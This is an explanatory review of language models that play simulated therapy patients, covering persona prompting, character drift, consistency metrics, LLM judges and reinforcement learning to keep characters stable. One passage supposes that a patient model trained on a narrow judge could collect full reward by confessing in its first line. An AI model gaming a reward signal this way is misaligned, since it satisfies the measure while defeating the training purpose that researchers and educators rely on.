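# Character consistency and resistance in language models that play patients

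## What a simulated patient is and why its character matters

A simulated patient is a language model instructed to speak as a particular patient or therapy client. Trainee counsellors practise on simulated patients, developers of AI therapists test their systems on them, and researchers use them to write counselling conversations in bulk. An early example of the idea is PARRY, a chatbot that the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues built in 1972 to imitate a person with paranoid schizophrenia. They built it to study paranoia, not for teaching (Cabrera Lozoya, Conway and colleagues, 2025, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Simulated Psychotherapy Client Interactions*).

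PARRY ran on hand-written rules. A language model needs only a description of the patient, which makes simulated patients cheap. Cook, Overgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Patients Using Large Language Models*, paid about half a dollar per conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. They cite a survey in which 85% of custom-built virtual patients of the older kind had cost more than $10,000 per case. But a description does not guarantee that the simulated patient will stay the same person for a whole session or be as difficult as real patients.

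### How persona prompting works

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far, which Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁…wₙ). A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. To simulate a patient, the designer puts a written description of the character, called the persona, at the start of the text, usually in the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the conversation. A likely continuation is then something such a patient might say.

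In an invented example, Dennis's wife has sent him to a counsellor about his drinking. His persona might read: "You are Dennis, 45, a warehouse supervisor. You drink five or six beers most evenings. Your wife made this appointment after an argument. You do not think you have a problem and you expect a lecture."

When the counsellor types a question, the software sends it to the model along with the persona, and the model returns a reply. When the counsellor types again, the software sends the persona, the first question, the first reply and the second question, and the model processes all of it to produce the next reply. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, describes the company's interface as stateless by default, so each request has to include the full history. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same arrangement. Both companies can also store the transcript on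 their own servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the reply still depends on that text, and OpenAI bills every earlier token in a chain of replies as input.

So at the twelfth turn, Dennis has no mood beyond what is in the transcript. Anthropic allows a developer to write his first eleven answers by hand, and the model would continue as if it had produced them.

The model also doesn't settle in advance the facts that the persona leaves out. If the counsellor asks whether Dennis's father drank, the model makes up an answer, and generating the same reply again may produce the opposite one. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it, whereas a language model only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the model may name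 a different object. They compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre rather than a conventional actor who has studied the part beforehand. The model can write its choice into hidden notes, which fixes the problem for that one fact, though the notes are just more text for it to read.

Early systems often gave models personas with little beyond demographics and a presenting complaint. According to *PatientAct* (2026), the models then made up the rest during the session, including the client's beliefs.

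The persona also becomes a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows. After twenty exchanges, Dennis's forty words of persona may be followed by a thousand or more words of dialogue, and Shanahan and colleagues expect the dialogue to extend or overwrite the brief opening description. Very long conversations reach the limit of the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can handle in one request. Cabrera Lozoya and colleagues dealt with this by having a separate module summarise earlier messages, so the model later works from a summary of what its character said, without the exact words.

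Designers often use emphatic instructions to keep the model in character. In *Conversational AI for Virtual Standardized Patients using a Speech-to-Speech LLM*, Emerson, Evanini and colleagues (2026) gave Amazon's voice model Nova Sonic a system prompt with lines such as "YOU ARE A PATIENT ONLY. NEVER SWITCH ROLES." The prompt also listed phrases the model must never use, including offers of help. Twenty medical students then interviewed it. When a student paused, the model still sometimes broke character and asked about the student's symptoms. The interviews averaged about four and a half minutes, so a model can break character even in a short conversation.

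### The human standardized patient

Medical schools have hired people to play patients since the 1960s. Educators call them standardized or simulated patients more or less interchangeably, but "standardized patient" distinguishes them from the software. *The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) Standards of Best Practice (SOBP)* (Lewis, Bohnert and colleagues, 2017) defines standardization as consistency and accuracy, both within one person's performance and between several people who play the same role. The amount of standardization a session needs depends on its purpose. A licensing exam is unfair unless every candidate faces the same patient, while in ordinary teaching a performer may adapt the role to suit the learner.

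This consistency takes preparation. For the Swiss medical licensing exam, trainers spend five days agreeing on how to play the scripts, film a model performance of each case and then train the performers in two sessions of two hours. Schnabel, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated patients' role-portrayal in the clinical skills part...*, report on 1,803 encounters that observers rated live over five exams. The observers answered "do not agree" no more than 5% of the time on any item. Many of them were judging performers whom they or their colleagues had trained, so the ratings were probably too favourable. *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients*, a study of four exam cases, found that people playing the same role differed mainly in facial expression, and that what they said did not differ significantly on most items.

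Unlike a language model, an actor who plays Dennis has decided who Dennis is before the candidate walks in, and remembers it from one sentence to the next. But the model is available at any hour, and psychotherapy training, unlike medical training, had few actors to begin with. *Standardized patients in psychotherapy training and clinical supervision*, a trial protocol, says the field has recognised their advantages only in recent years.

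### What a lost character spoils

Student counsellors get little practice with real clients, partly because a beginner can harm a vulnerable person. If a simulated patient such as Dennis turns agreeable after ten minutes whatever the student does, the student will credit the change to whatever they said last. A simulated patient can also volunteer too much. Students in the study by Emerson and colleagues complained that the model offered findings they had not asked about, which defeats the point of practising an interview.

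Trainees may learn from how a simulated patient reacts. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise on simulated patients with or without AI feedback. In the group without feedback, the share of messages that showed strong empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points. Inappropriate suggestions also fell, by 5.9 points. The researchers suggest that trainees made fewer bad suggestions because the simulated patients met suggestions with scepticism, and showed less empathy because the patients reacted to an empathetic remark much as they did to any other. This explanation was offered after the fact, and the trial did not test it, since it varied the feedback and not the patients. If the explanation is right, the fault was easy to miss, since between 88 and 92 of the 94 participants rated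 each patient as authentic.

**Testing AI therapists.** *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) describes the patient in these tests as part of the measuring instrument, because its answers determine what evidence the interviewer can get. If Dennis softens on his own, a poor therapist looks effective. If he stays pleasant after a tactless remark, the test misses the therapist's mistake.

Some researchers generate synthetic counselling conversations to train counsellor models, and *PSI-Bench* (2026) observes that these projects give less priority to designing and evaluating the patient. A student may notice that a simulated patient is implausible, but a model in training has nothing to compare the conversation with. If the patients in its data give in at the first suggestion, the model is likely to learn that first suggestions work.

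### The claim and its premises

Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, who tested AI therapists on simulated drinkers, put the complaint in one sentence: "unconstrained LLM agents often lack consistency or fail to model resistance authentically". (LLM stands for large language model.) Recent work, they continue, addresses this by grounding simulations in real clinical data or in established social-science theory. Their example of a theory is the Interest-Rights-Power framework, an account of how people argue in disputes. The passage belongs to their review of earlier work and reports no experiment, so its support has to come from elsewhere. It contains four premises:

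1. Characters drift. Left with a persona and nothing more, the model moves away from it over the conversation, though nothing in the conversation justifies the change.
2. Resistance is inauthentic. The model does not hold back, deflect or object in the way that real patients do.
3. Clinical data helps. Personas or behaviour drawn from real records and conversations reduce these faults.
4. Theory helps. Rules taken from an established theory reduce them too.

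Each of these could be true while the others are false. For example, a Dennis who rejects every remark in the same flat tone for an hour has not drifted, but no clinician would recognise him as a real patient. The first premise is also narrower than the original wording, "lack consistency", which covers sudden breaks like those that Emerson's students met as well as gradual drift. The premises about data and theory are comparative, so good marks for a grounded patient prove little unless somebody has run the same model without the grounding.

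### How researchers measure a character

Most studies use rating scales. Steenstra and colleagues asked nine people with training in psychology or nursing how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that the simulated patient had stayed in character and true to its persona. The mean was 3.60, between neutral and agreement. Scales differ in length and direction. Cook and colleagues used a scale of 1 to 6, where 6 was best, while Rudolph, Engert and Albrecht (2026), in *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training*, used 0 to 2, where 0 was best.

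Researchers can use questionnaires from ordinary clinical practice, such as the Patient Health Questionnaire-9, which measures the severity of depression. They can have the model fill one in while it plays the patient (self-report) or have other people score what the patient said in the session (observer rating). The results may conflict. For example, Dennis could deny a drinking problem on every item of a questionnaire but, in the same session, thank the counsellor for helping him see that he has one.

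Self-report has a further weakness, because the model can see the persona description when it answers. Steenstra and colleagues gave each simulated patient its full description, including numerical levels for traits such as hopelessness, and then had it complete standard questionnaires. The answers matched the assigned name, age and smoking status perfectly. This shows that the model can turn a description into questionnaire answers, but it is not evidence of how the model behaves forty minutes into a conversation.

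Human raters are slow and expensive, so many studies use an LLM judge, a language model that scores the transcripts. Rudolph and colleagues gave GPT-4 essentially the same instructions as their human raters. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) cites over 80% agreement between such judges and human preferences, but also notes that judges are known to favour answers in certain positions, longer answers and their own output. The last bias is a concern when the same model plays the patient and scores the transcripts.

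Whoever does the rating, the scores mean little if a second rater would have given different ones. Raw percentages of agreement mislead here. Suppose two raters label 100 of Dennis's replies as in or out of character, each labels 90 as in character, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Raters who handed out the same labels at random would already agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

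where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the conversations. It ranges from 0, where the scores are all noise, to 1, where the raters are interchangeable. When three physicians rated the overall authenticity of dialogues for Cook and colleagues, the coefficient was 0.34. By a common convention, that is fair agreement (0.21 to 0.40), below moderate (up to 0.60) and substantial (up to 0.80).

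Spearman's rho compares only rank order, running from −1 for a reversed order through 0 for no relation to 1 for an identical order, so it can be high when kappa is low. In the questionnaire check by Steenstra and colleagues, cannabis problem severity had a rho of 0.89 and a kappa of 0.32 because the model ranked the patients almost correctly but often put them in the wrong severity category.

Kappa is also unreliable when one label is rare, as "out of character" was in Dennis's case. For that reason, Louie and colleagues reported plain percentages instead of kappa when three experts labelled 370 counsellor messages. None of these coefficients can detect an error that all the raters share.

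## How consistency is defined, scored and trained

Consistency means agreement with both the persona and the model's own earlier statements, and a simulated patient can have one without the other. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) measured the two separately, added a third measure based on questions, and trained a small model to score higher. They did this partly because simulated patients with depression tended to be "cured" after a few turns, which is a failure of resistance as much as of consistency.

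### Three measures

All three measures use an LLM judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Its output, J(x, y), is 1 if the text y is consistent with the reference x and 0 if it is not.

Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of the patient's lines that agree with the persona:

C = (1/T) × Σₜ J(P, rₜ)

P is the persona together with the task description, rₜ is the patient's t-th line, and T is the number of lines the patient speaks. The sum Σₜ runs over the verdicts for lines 1 to T. The judge receives each line without the surrounding conversation and writes one sentence of reasoning followed by yes or no.

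Line-to-line consistency leaves the persona out and compares the patient's lines with each other:

C = 1/(T − 1) × Σₜ minᵢ J(rᵢ, rₜ)

The sum starts at the second line because the first has no earlier line to contradict, so the divisor is T − 1. For each line rₜ, the index i runs over all the patient's earlier lines, and min picks the lowest verdict, so a conflict with any earlier line gives rₜ a score of 0. In practice, the judge gets the whole conversation so far and lists the earlier lines that clearly conflict with rₜ.

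Question-and-answer consistency tests whether the model still gives the right answers about its character:

C = 1/(TK) × Σₜ Σₖ J(aₖ, âₜₖ)

The judge writes five multiple-choice questions based on the persona (for Dennis, one might be who made the appointment). The model answers them in character, and the judge marks the answers. K is the number of questions, aₖ is the correct answer to question k according to the persona, and âₜₖ is the model's answer to that question after turn t. The double sum covers every question at every turn.

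Suppose Dennis speaks four lines in a session:

1. "I booked this appointment myself."
2. "I've known for years that I drink too much."
3. "My wife has no idea I'm here."
4. "I want to stop, and I'm glad you're helping me."

All four lines clash with his persona, in which his wife made the appointment and he sees no problem, so his prompt-to-line score is 0/4 = 0. But no line clashes with an earlier one, so his line-to-line score is 3/3 = 1. If the fourth line were instead "I don't have a drinking problem," Dennis would be back in character, and his prompt-to-line score would rise to 1/4. But his line-to-line score would fall to 2/3, because the new line contradicts the second.

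This measure is a form of self-report, and as with the questionnaires of Steenstra and colleagues, the model can see the persona when it answers. It could therefore score 20 out of 20 on the questions even if every line it spoke in the session was wrong.

Deborah, a chat partner in the study's sample conversations, behaves much like the first version of Dennis. Her persona places her in West Virginia, but she copies the other speaker's sentence about the parks of Duluth, Minnesota, and repeats it almost word for word until the conversation ends. The judge marked all three lines as contradicting her persona, though they don't contradict each other.

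Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, argue that checking whether a model agrees with itself only shows that surface details, such as a name and occupation, stay stable, and misses the traits that govern how someone reacts. They instead compare how a model in role describes itself with how it behaves. The model fills in an 18-item personality questionnaire five times, picks responses to 30 situations and writes free answers to 18 prompts. The score is the correlation between the questionnaire and the behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. For 75 well-known people and fictional characters, it averaged 0.74 when the persona was only a stretch of dialogue and 0.92 when the persona stated the traits outright. This method would catch a Dennis who describes himself as stubborn and then gives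 in to everyone, but not one who gives in only after half an hour of talk, because each situation is tested separately.

### What untrained models score

Abdulhai and colleagues tested three small open models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, in three roles: a patient with a therapist, a student with a teacher, and a partner in casual conversation. A language model also played the other side. The conversations were 10, 20, 40 or 60 lines long and totaled about 39,000 lines.

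OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini wrote the 100 patient personas. They vary in main concern, emotional themes, coping habits and manner towards the therapist, such as guarded or over-explaining. The researchers drew these dimensions from diagnostic manuals and clinical texts. No persona came from a real patient's record. One typical persona, three sentences long, describes Alex, a 34-year-old IT technician with severe imposter syndrome who credits his successes to luck and deflects praise.

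The researchers reminded the models to stay in role, and when a model forgot its role entirely they generated the reply again. The scores therefore leave out the crudest failures, like the patient that starts asking about the student's symptoms. They are averages, from 0 to 1:

| Role | Model | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line | Question-and-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
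| Patient | Gemma-2-2B | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Patient | Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Student | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Student | Gemma-2-2B | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Student | Mistral-7B | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Chat partner | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Chat partner | Gemma-2-2B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Chat partner | Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The models seldom contradicted themselves. Line-to-line consistency was 0.90 or higher in seven of the nine cases, while agreement with the persona reached that level in only one. As a chat partner, Llama almost never contradicted an earlier line, but more than a third of its lines did not fit its character. When Llama played a patient, however, nearly one line in three conflicted with an earlier one, so the researchers overstate the result when they call line-to-line consistency "uniformly high".

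These small models had average prompt-to-line scores of 0.73 as patients, 0.69 as students and 0.82 as chat partners, so the patient was not their worst role. In a sample of 30 conversations, the larger Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B scored about 0.95 or higher as students and chat partners, but only 0.64 and 0.46 as patients. Greater size seems to have improved consistency in the other roles but left it the same or worse for patients. Llama-3.1-70B was also the judge, so it gave itself the low patient score. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

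An average score does not show when the inconsistent lines occurred. A score of 0.5 could come from a patient who alternates between fitting and not fitting the persona, or from one who drifts, fitting it for the first half of the session but not the second. Comparing conversations of different lengths helps to distinguish the two. Llama's prompt-to-line score as a patient fell from 0.74 in 10-line conversations to 0.57 in 60-line ones. If the first 10 lines of the long conversations also averaged 0.74, the remaining 50 averaged about 0.54. However, the same model's score as a chat partner rose from 0.49 to 0.71 over the same lengths, so scores do not always fall in longer conversations, even for one model.

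Llama's and Mistral's line-to-line scores rose as conversations grew longer. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that off-persona lines accumulate and agree with one another, as Dennis's did. They therefore consider line-to-line consistency unreliable on its own and chose prompt-to-line consistency as the training target.

### Training a patient to stay in character

Reinforcement learning scores what a model does and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers usually train the assistant this way and keep the simulated person it talks to fixed. Abdulhai and colleagues instead trained the patient and kept the therapist fixed.

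They first put Llama-3.1-8B through supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's internal weights so that it becomes more likely to produce the lines in a dataset. The dataset was the set of conversations that the three models had already generated. Then came the reinforcement learning, which for Dennis would go like this:

1. The model receives the persona and the conversation so far and produces Dennis's next line. The whole line counts as a single action, rather than each word.
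2. The judge compares the line with the persona. Its verdict becomes the reward, a number from 0 to 1.
3. The therapist model replies, and the first two steps repeat until the conversation is complete.
4. An algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the weights so that lines with better rewards than expected become more probable. It limits the size of each adjustment, so that a few lucky lines can't pull the model too far.
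5. The adjusted model produces fresh conversations, and the cycle starts again.

No human rates anything during training, so it is fairly cheap, at about ten hours on three to five high-end processors per role. The researchers compared the result with the untrained model, with supervised fine-tuning alone and with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO learns from a fixed set of lines that carry the label desired or undesired, here the judge's scores rounded to 1 or 0. These are the patient's prompt-to-line scores:

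| Lines in the conversation | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| 60 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| All lengths | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.90 |

PPO raised the patient's score from 0.657 to 0.904, a relative gain of 37.6%, which means the share of lines that did not fit the persona fell from about 34% to 10%. The relative gain was 20.6% for the student and 58.5% for the chat partner. PPO also made the decline with length much smaller, though the trained patient's score still fell from 0.95 to 0.88.

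The two other methods, supervised fine-tuning and KTO, made the patient worse than no training did. Supervised fine-tuning probably did so because it imitates everything in its dataset, which included the models' bad lines as well as the good ones. That can't fully explain KTO's result, since KTO did have the judge's labels, and the researchers don't explain it. As a chat partner, the model did almost as well with supervised fine-tuning (0.980) as with PPO (0.981), so the extra effort of reinforcement learning was worthwhile mainly in the other two roles.

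There are reasons to discount the 37.6%. The test used 40 new conversations but only 10 personas, all from the existing set, so it does not show that the trained model would stay in a character it had never played. The same judge gave the training rewards and the final scores, so the model may have learned what that judge scores highly as well as how to stay in character. Abdulhai and colleagues write that human ratings of the trained model's conversations support the gains, but they report no human scores from before and after training.

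The researchers also checked whether training had side effects. On AlpacaEval-2, a general test of instruction following, the trained model scored about the same as before. GPT-4o-mini then rated ten of the trained patient's conversations, giving the patient 85% for clarity but 40% for adaptivity and 35% for informativeness. The trained chat partner got 72% for both adaptivity and informativeness. The untrained patient was not rated, so it is unclear whether training lowered the patient's scores, but a model that had learned to restate its persona in every line would get similar ratings. Even before training, Mistral scored higher than Llama on consistency but produced less varied dialogue, and the researchers suggest a trade-off between richness and stability.

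### How far to trust the judge

Some of the judge's published verdicts are wrong. Alex, the technician with imposter syndrome, scored 0.4 in one conversation because the judge rejected three of his five lines. In the first, he feels that he is on borrowed time and that one wrong move will bring everything down. The judge rejected it on the grounds that fear of failure is the opposite of self-doubt. Another rejected line was about a humble father who played down his own accomplishments. A clinician would probably find all three lines typical of imposter syndrome, in which case Alex should have scored 1.

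The judge was instructed to answer "yes" when a line contradicted the persona. But in a student's conversation, it answered "yes" three times after explaining that the line matched the student's learning style. The student's score of 0.4 makes sense only if the software counted those three answers as contradictions.

To find out how common such errors were, Abdulhai and colleagues had thirty people recruited online rate 75 snippets of dialogue from 1 (completely inconsistent) to 6 (completely consistent). Participants needed good English and a high-school education, but not clinical training. The researchers counted ratings of 4 and above as "consistent" and calculated Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two raters.

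The paper reports two sets of agreement figures. According to its text, the human raters agreed with each other 69% of the time, with a kappa of 0.063, and the judge agreed with them 77% of the time, with a kappa of 0.400. According to its tables, the human figures are 73% and 0.303, and the judge's are 80% and 0.552. Abdulhai and colleagues repeat the lower set on their project page and don't explain the difference in either place. The difference matters because a kappa of 0.063 is barely above chance, while 0.303 counts as fair agreement.

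In the tables, agreement between humans on the patient conversations alone is 75%, with a kappa of 0.259. The kappa is low partly because most of the labels were "consistent", but if the labels had been evenly split, 75% agreement would still give a kappa of only 0.50.

So people did not share a clear idea of when a patient's line fits the persona, and a judge can't be accurate about a question that has no settled answer. Abdulhai and colleagues' test does not support their conclusion that their judge is more reliable than human raters. They describe the test as measuring agreement with the human consensus, which is easier to match than another individual's ratings because individual quirks cancel out. The judge may do no better than a typical person would on the same test.

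The judge's mistakes affect some findings more than others. Random mistakes would make differences between models harder to detect, and are unlikely to explain a rise from 0.66 to 0.90. Systematic mistakes are more serious because training rewards whatever the judge wrongly scores as consistent. If the judge regularly scores vulnerability as inconsistency, PPO will produce a less vulnerable patient.

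Rudolph and colleagues also found low agreement when raters scored a simulated counselling client. Krippendorff's alpha, another coefficient where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.28 for whether replies fitted the persona and 0.46 for whether they fitted the conversation. GPT-4, as judge, called 24% of the replies inconsistent with the persona, against 1% to 9% for the three humans. Most of the replies it rejected followed a counsellor's message that the researchers had deliberately made rude, unethical or off-topic, and GPT-4 usually marked the client down for the counsellor's behaviour. This is a serious defect in a judge for counselling practice, because beginners will say clumsy things.

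*PatientHub* (2026), a software framework for simulated patients, uses an LLM judge from a different company than the model that plays the patient, to reduce models' bias towards their own output. Its developers still found LLM judges too unreliable at checking facts against a persona, because the judge mistook omissions and paraphrases for contradictions. They also cite earlier work in which judges' scores correlated only weakly, or even negatively, with experts' ratings.

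Raters seem to agree more when the question is more specific. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), three annotators agreed well with an LLM judge on whether a model embodied its assigned persona (kappas of 0.77 to 0.83). They agreed less with the judge on whether the model's style stayed consistent across turns (0.06 to 0.51), and they agreed poorly with each other on this too. The researchers suggest that a persona gives raters something explicit to check against, while style is a matter of taste. Agreement may also improve when raters can compare replies. Alpha rose to 0.60 when Rudolph and colleagues showed their raters the replies of several models side by side.

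### When fidelity punishes improvement

Suppose Dennis's counsellor listens for forty minutes without lecturing him, and he says, "Maybe I do drink more than I let on." His persona states that he does not think he has a problem, so the line would probably score 0 on prompt-to-line consistency. It would get the same score in the first minute, because the judge is given only the line and the persona, not the earlier conversation. Training on this score makes the admission less likely in both cases. A student could then counsel the trained Dennis well and still make no progress.

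One of the sample conversations comes close to this. Henry, a 47-year-old construction manager, hides his frustration behind jokes and thinks talking about feelings is a waste of time. The researchers had instructed the therapist model to "gently push past surface-level responses", and it kept asking about his guardedness. Henry scoffed, then admitted he worried about his work suffering, and in his fifth line said he was afraid people would find out he was less put together than he pretended. The judge accepted the first four lines and rejected the fifth as too vulnerable for Henry. A counselling teacher might call that admission the best moment of the session, or might object that a man like Henry would not open up after five exchanges. Either view depends on what the therapist did to prompt the admission, which the judge could not take into account.

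Abdulhai and colleagues call adherence to a predefined persona "a narrow and static interpretation of identity" and acknowledge that their method "may in fact penalize justified shifts in tone or perspective", especially in mental health counselling. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of chat assistants with simulated users, is more lenient and does not treat a reasoned change of mind as a contradiction by itself.

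One argument for the stricter measure is that untrained patients tend to recover too easily, after a few kind words, and pushing them back towards the persona corrects that. A person with severe depression is also unlikely to get well in one session. A somewhat too rigid patient may do little harm in a comparison of AI therapists if every therapist faces the same one. It does more harm in teaching, where students need to find out which of their remarks make a difference.

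A designer could write the change into the persona, for example by adding that Dennis will admit to drinking more if the counsellor does not lecture him. His admission would then fit the persona, but a judge that sees only the admission can't check whether the counsellor lectured him. The model playing Dennis could therefore earn the full reward by confessing in its first line.

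## How far a character drifts over a conversation

Drift is a gradual move away from the assigned character that nothing in the conversation justifies. As the number of turns grows, the replies move further from the character in a consistent direction, rather than scattering around it.

A character drifts when it gradually departs from its persona and nothing in the conversation justifies the change. Suppose Dennis, a simulated patient, scoffs at the first question about his drinking, shrugs at the fifth and offers to cut down at the tenth. He has drifted if the counsellor has done nothing to win him over, but the same answers might be a success if the counsellor has earned his trust. Steenstra and colleagues call these two cases "technical drift" and "therapeutic evolution", and ask future researchers to tell them apart. Drift also differs from two other problems. If Dennis mentions two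 daughters early in the session and only a son later, he has contradicted himself, but his next reply may fit the persona perfectly. If he thanks the counsellor warmly in his first line, his character was wrong from the start, and a one-minute conversation would show it as well as an hour-long one.

Some researchers expect a drifting patient to move towards the model's ordinary behaviour, which leans towards agreeableness, but drift can also go the other way. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* found that patients played by four of five models reported more severe symptoms as a neutral conversation went on, by 0.08 to 0.22 points on a scale of 0 to 6. Their scores were already too high at the first measurement, so the drift made them less accurate.

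### Twenty points in twenty-eight turns

Llama's falling consistency scores as a patient came from comparing short conversations with long ones. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) instead measured the same conversations repeatedly. Their characters were students with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. ADHD suits this kind of study because diagnostic manuals describe its symptoms in detail and many of them come up in conversation. The persona had two versions, one with the symptoms "often" and one with them "sometimes".

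Four models from 2026 played the student: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. DeepSeek also played the friend, a sympathetic listener who asks questions and doesn't tell stories of their own. The researchers ran 25 conversations for each combination of model, persona and experimental condition, for a total of 1,200. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 by the student and 14 by the friend.

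At a checkpoint after every four turns, the same four models acted as judges and rated the student on 18 symptoms from the Conners' Adult ADHD Rating Scales, an established questionnaire. They scored each symptom from 0 to 3, so the total could range from 0 to 54. The judges received only the latest four turns, without the persona. They agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.97 for their averaged score.

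In the 200 conversations without any intervention, the mean score fell from 27.5 at the first checkpoint to 7.6 at the seventh. It fell fastest at the beginning, dropping about 8 points between the first checkpoint at turn 4 and the second at turn 8. After that, it fell by an estimated 2.39 points per checkpoint, or about 12 points in total. The score was still falling when the conversations ended.

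The score measures how much of the character is visible at a given moment, so a score of 7.6 does not mean that the student had become calm and organised. The judges had to rate all 18 symptoms from four turns, which contain only two replies by the student. A student who spent both replies complaining about a classmate would probably get 0 for losing things, even if he had lost his homework that morning.

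### Prompts that slow the decline

The persona stayed in the system prompt throughout. Leins and colleagues tested whether an extra message would help. The software added the message to the student model's input before one reply and then removed it. The friend never received it.

One kind of message repeated the entire persona after the words "As a reminder of your persona". Another used two generic sentences to tell the model to remember its persona and continue in a way that reflected it. The researchers tried both kinds on a fixed schedule, after the second, fourth and sixth checkpoints, and with adaptive timing, where the software sent the message only if the score had moved at least about 4.3 points from the first checkpoint. That threshold was the typical spread of first-checkpoint scores between conversations.

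The last intervention named the behaviour that had faded:

1. The software compares the current rating of each of the 18 symptoms with its rating at the first checkpoint.
2. If the total has moved by the threshold or more, a separate monitor model receives the persona, the last four turns and a table of the differences.
3. The monitor writes two to four sentences that tell the student model what to show more or less of in the present situation.
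4. The student model gets this instruction for its next reply only.

For Dennis, such an instruction might read: "The counsellor has just suggested a drinking diary. You think diaries are for alcoholics. Turn the idea down and don't soften it."

| Intervention | Timing | First checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Points per checkpoint, from the second on | Cut in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
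| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | −2.39 | – |
| Generic reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | −1.86 | 22% |
| Generic reminder | Adaptive | 26.6 | 10.6 | −1.74 | 27% |
| Persona repeated | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | −1.56 | 35% |
| Persona repeated | Adaptive | 26.2 | 12.9 | −1.47 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | Adaptive | 26.6 | 18.9 | −0.32 | 87% |

All five interventions slowed the decline, but none stopped it. The percentages apply only to the period from the second checkpoint onward, since no message could take effect earlier. Over the whole conversation, the specific instructions reduced the fall from about 20 points to about 8, or by roughly 60%.

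Repeating the persona worked somewhat better than the generic reminder when the researchers pooled the results for both versions of the student. The difference was about as large within each version, but not statistically significant. For the student who has symptoms only "sometimes", generic reminders had no significant effect. With a generic reminder, the model has to infer what its character would do next, and a mild character provides fewer cues.

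The effect of a single message seems to wear off quickly. On the fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points between checkpoints when the software repeated the persona in between, and fell by 5.2 points when it did not. The second average includes the steep early drop, which exaggerates the difference. Because the last fixed message came right before the final segment, the 13.2 in the table probably makes the method look more effective than it is.

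Adaptive timing brought no overall gain. The students drifted so fast that they crossed the software's threshold for a reminder at nearly every opportunity. Half of the conversations with adaptive timing reached the maximum of five reminders, while those on the fixed schedule got three. This kind of detector also acts only after the character has drifted. The result might differ with a stricter threshold or a character that drifts more slowly.

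The 87% needs more caution than the smaller figures because the monitor worked from the same 18 symptoms that the judges then scored. Its instructions may have produced more ratable symptoms without improving the portrayal overall. Unlike the other messages, the instructions also drew on the recent conversation, fresh measurements and the work of an additional model, and Leins and colleagues never tried them on a fixed schedule. The number of messages is less likely to explain the result, since a separate run with five fixed repetitions of the persona instead of three left the final score almost unchanged, at 13.6.

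To try this on a simulated patient, a designer would first need a scale for the behaviour. Repeating the persona every few turns needs no measurement, and Leins and colleagues recommend it as the simple default.

### Would a real student do the same?

A real student with ADHD might mention fewer symptoms in the twentieth minute of a conversation than in the first, because people may start with the worst of a problem and then go into details. Mentioning fewer symptoms is therefore not necessarily a loss of character. Leins and colleagues had no human conversations for comparison, so we don't know how much of the 20-point drop would also appear in a real student.

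The steep early drop is harder to interpret because the study measured drift from each conversation's own first checkpoint. The persona included an instruction to talk honestly about school in a way that fitted the symptoms, so the student's opening replies may have been unusually full of symptoms. If so, part of the drop was a return to a more natural level. The specific instructions can also cause the opposite problem, because they pull a student that starts out too severe or too mild back to that wrong level.

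The friend's prompt limited the conversation to lectures, group work and homework, where ADHD symptoms tend to come up, so it should not have drifted to unrelated topics. The interventions also show that these conversations had room for more symptoms. But a real student would probably also talk more about their symptoms if reminded to.

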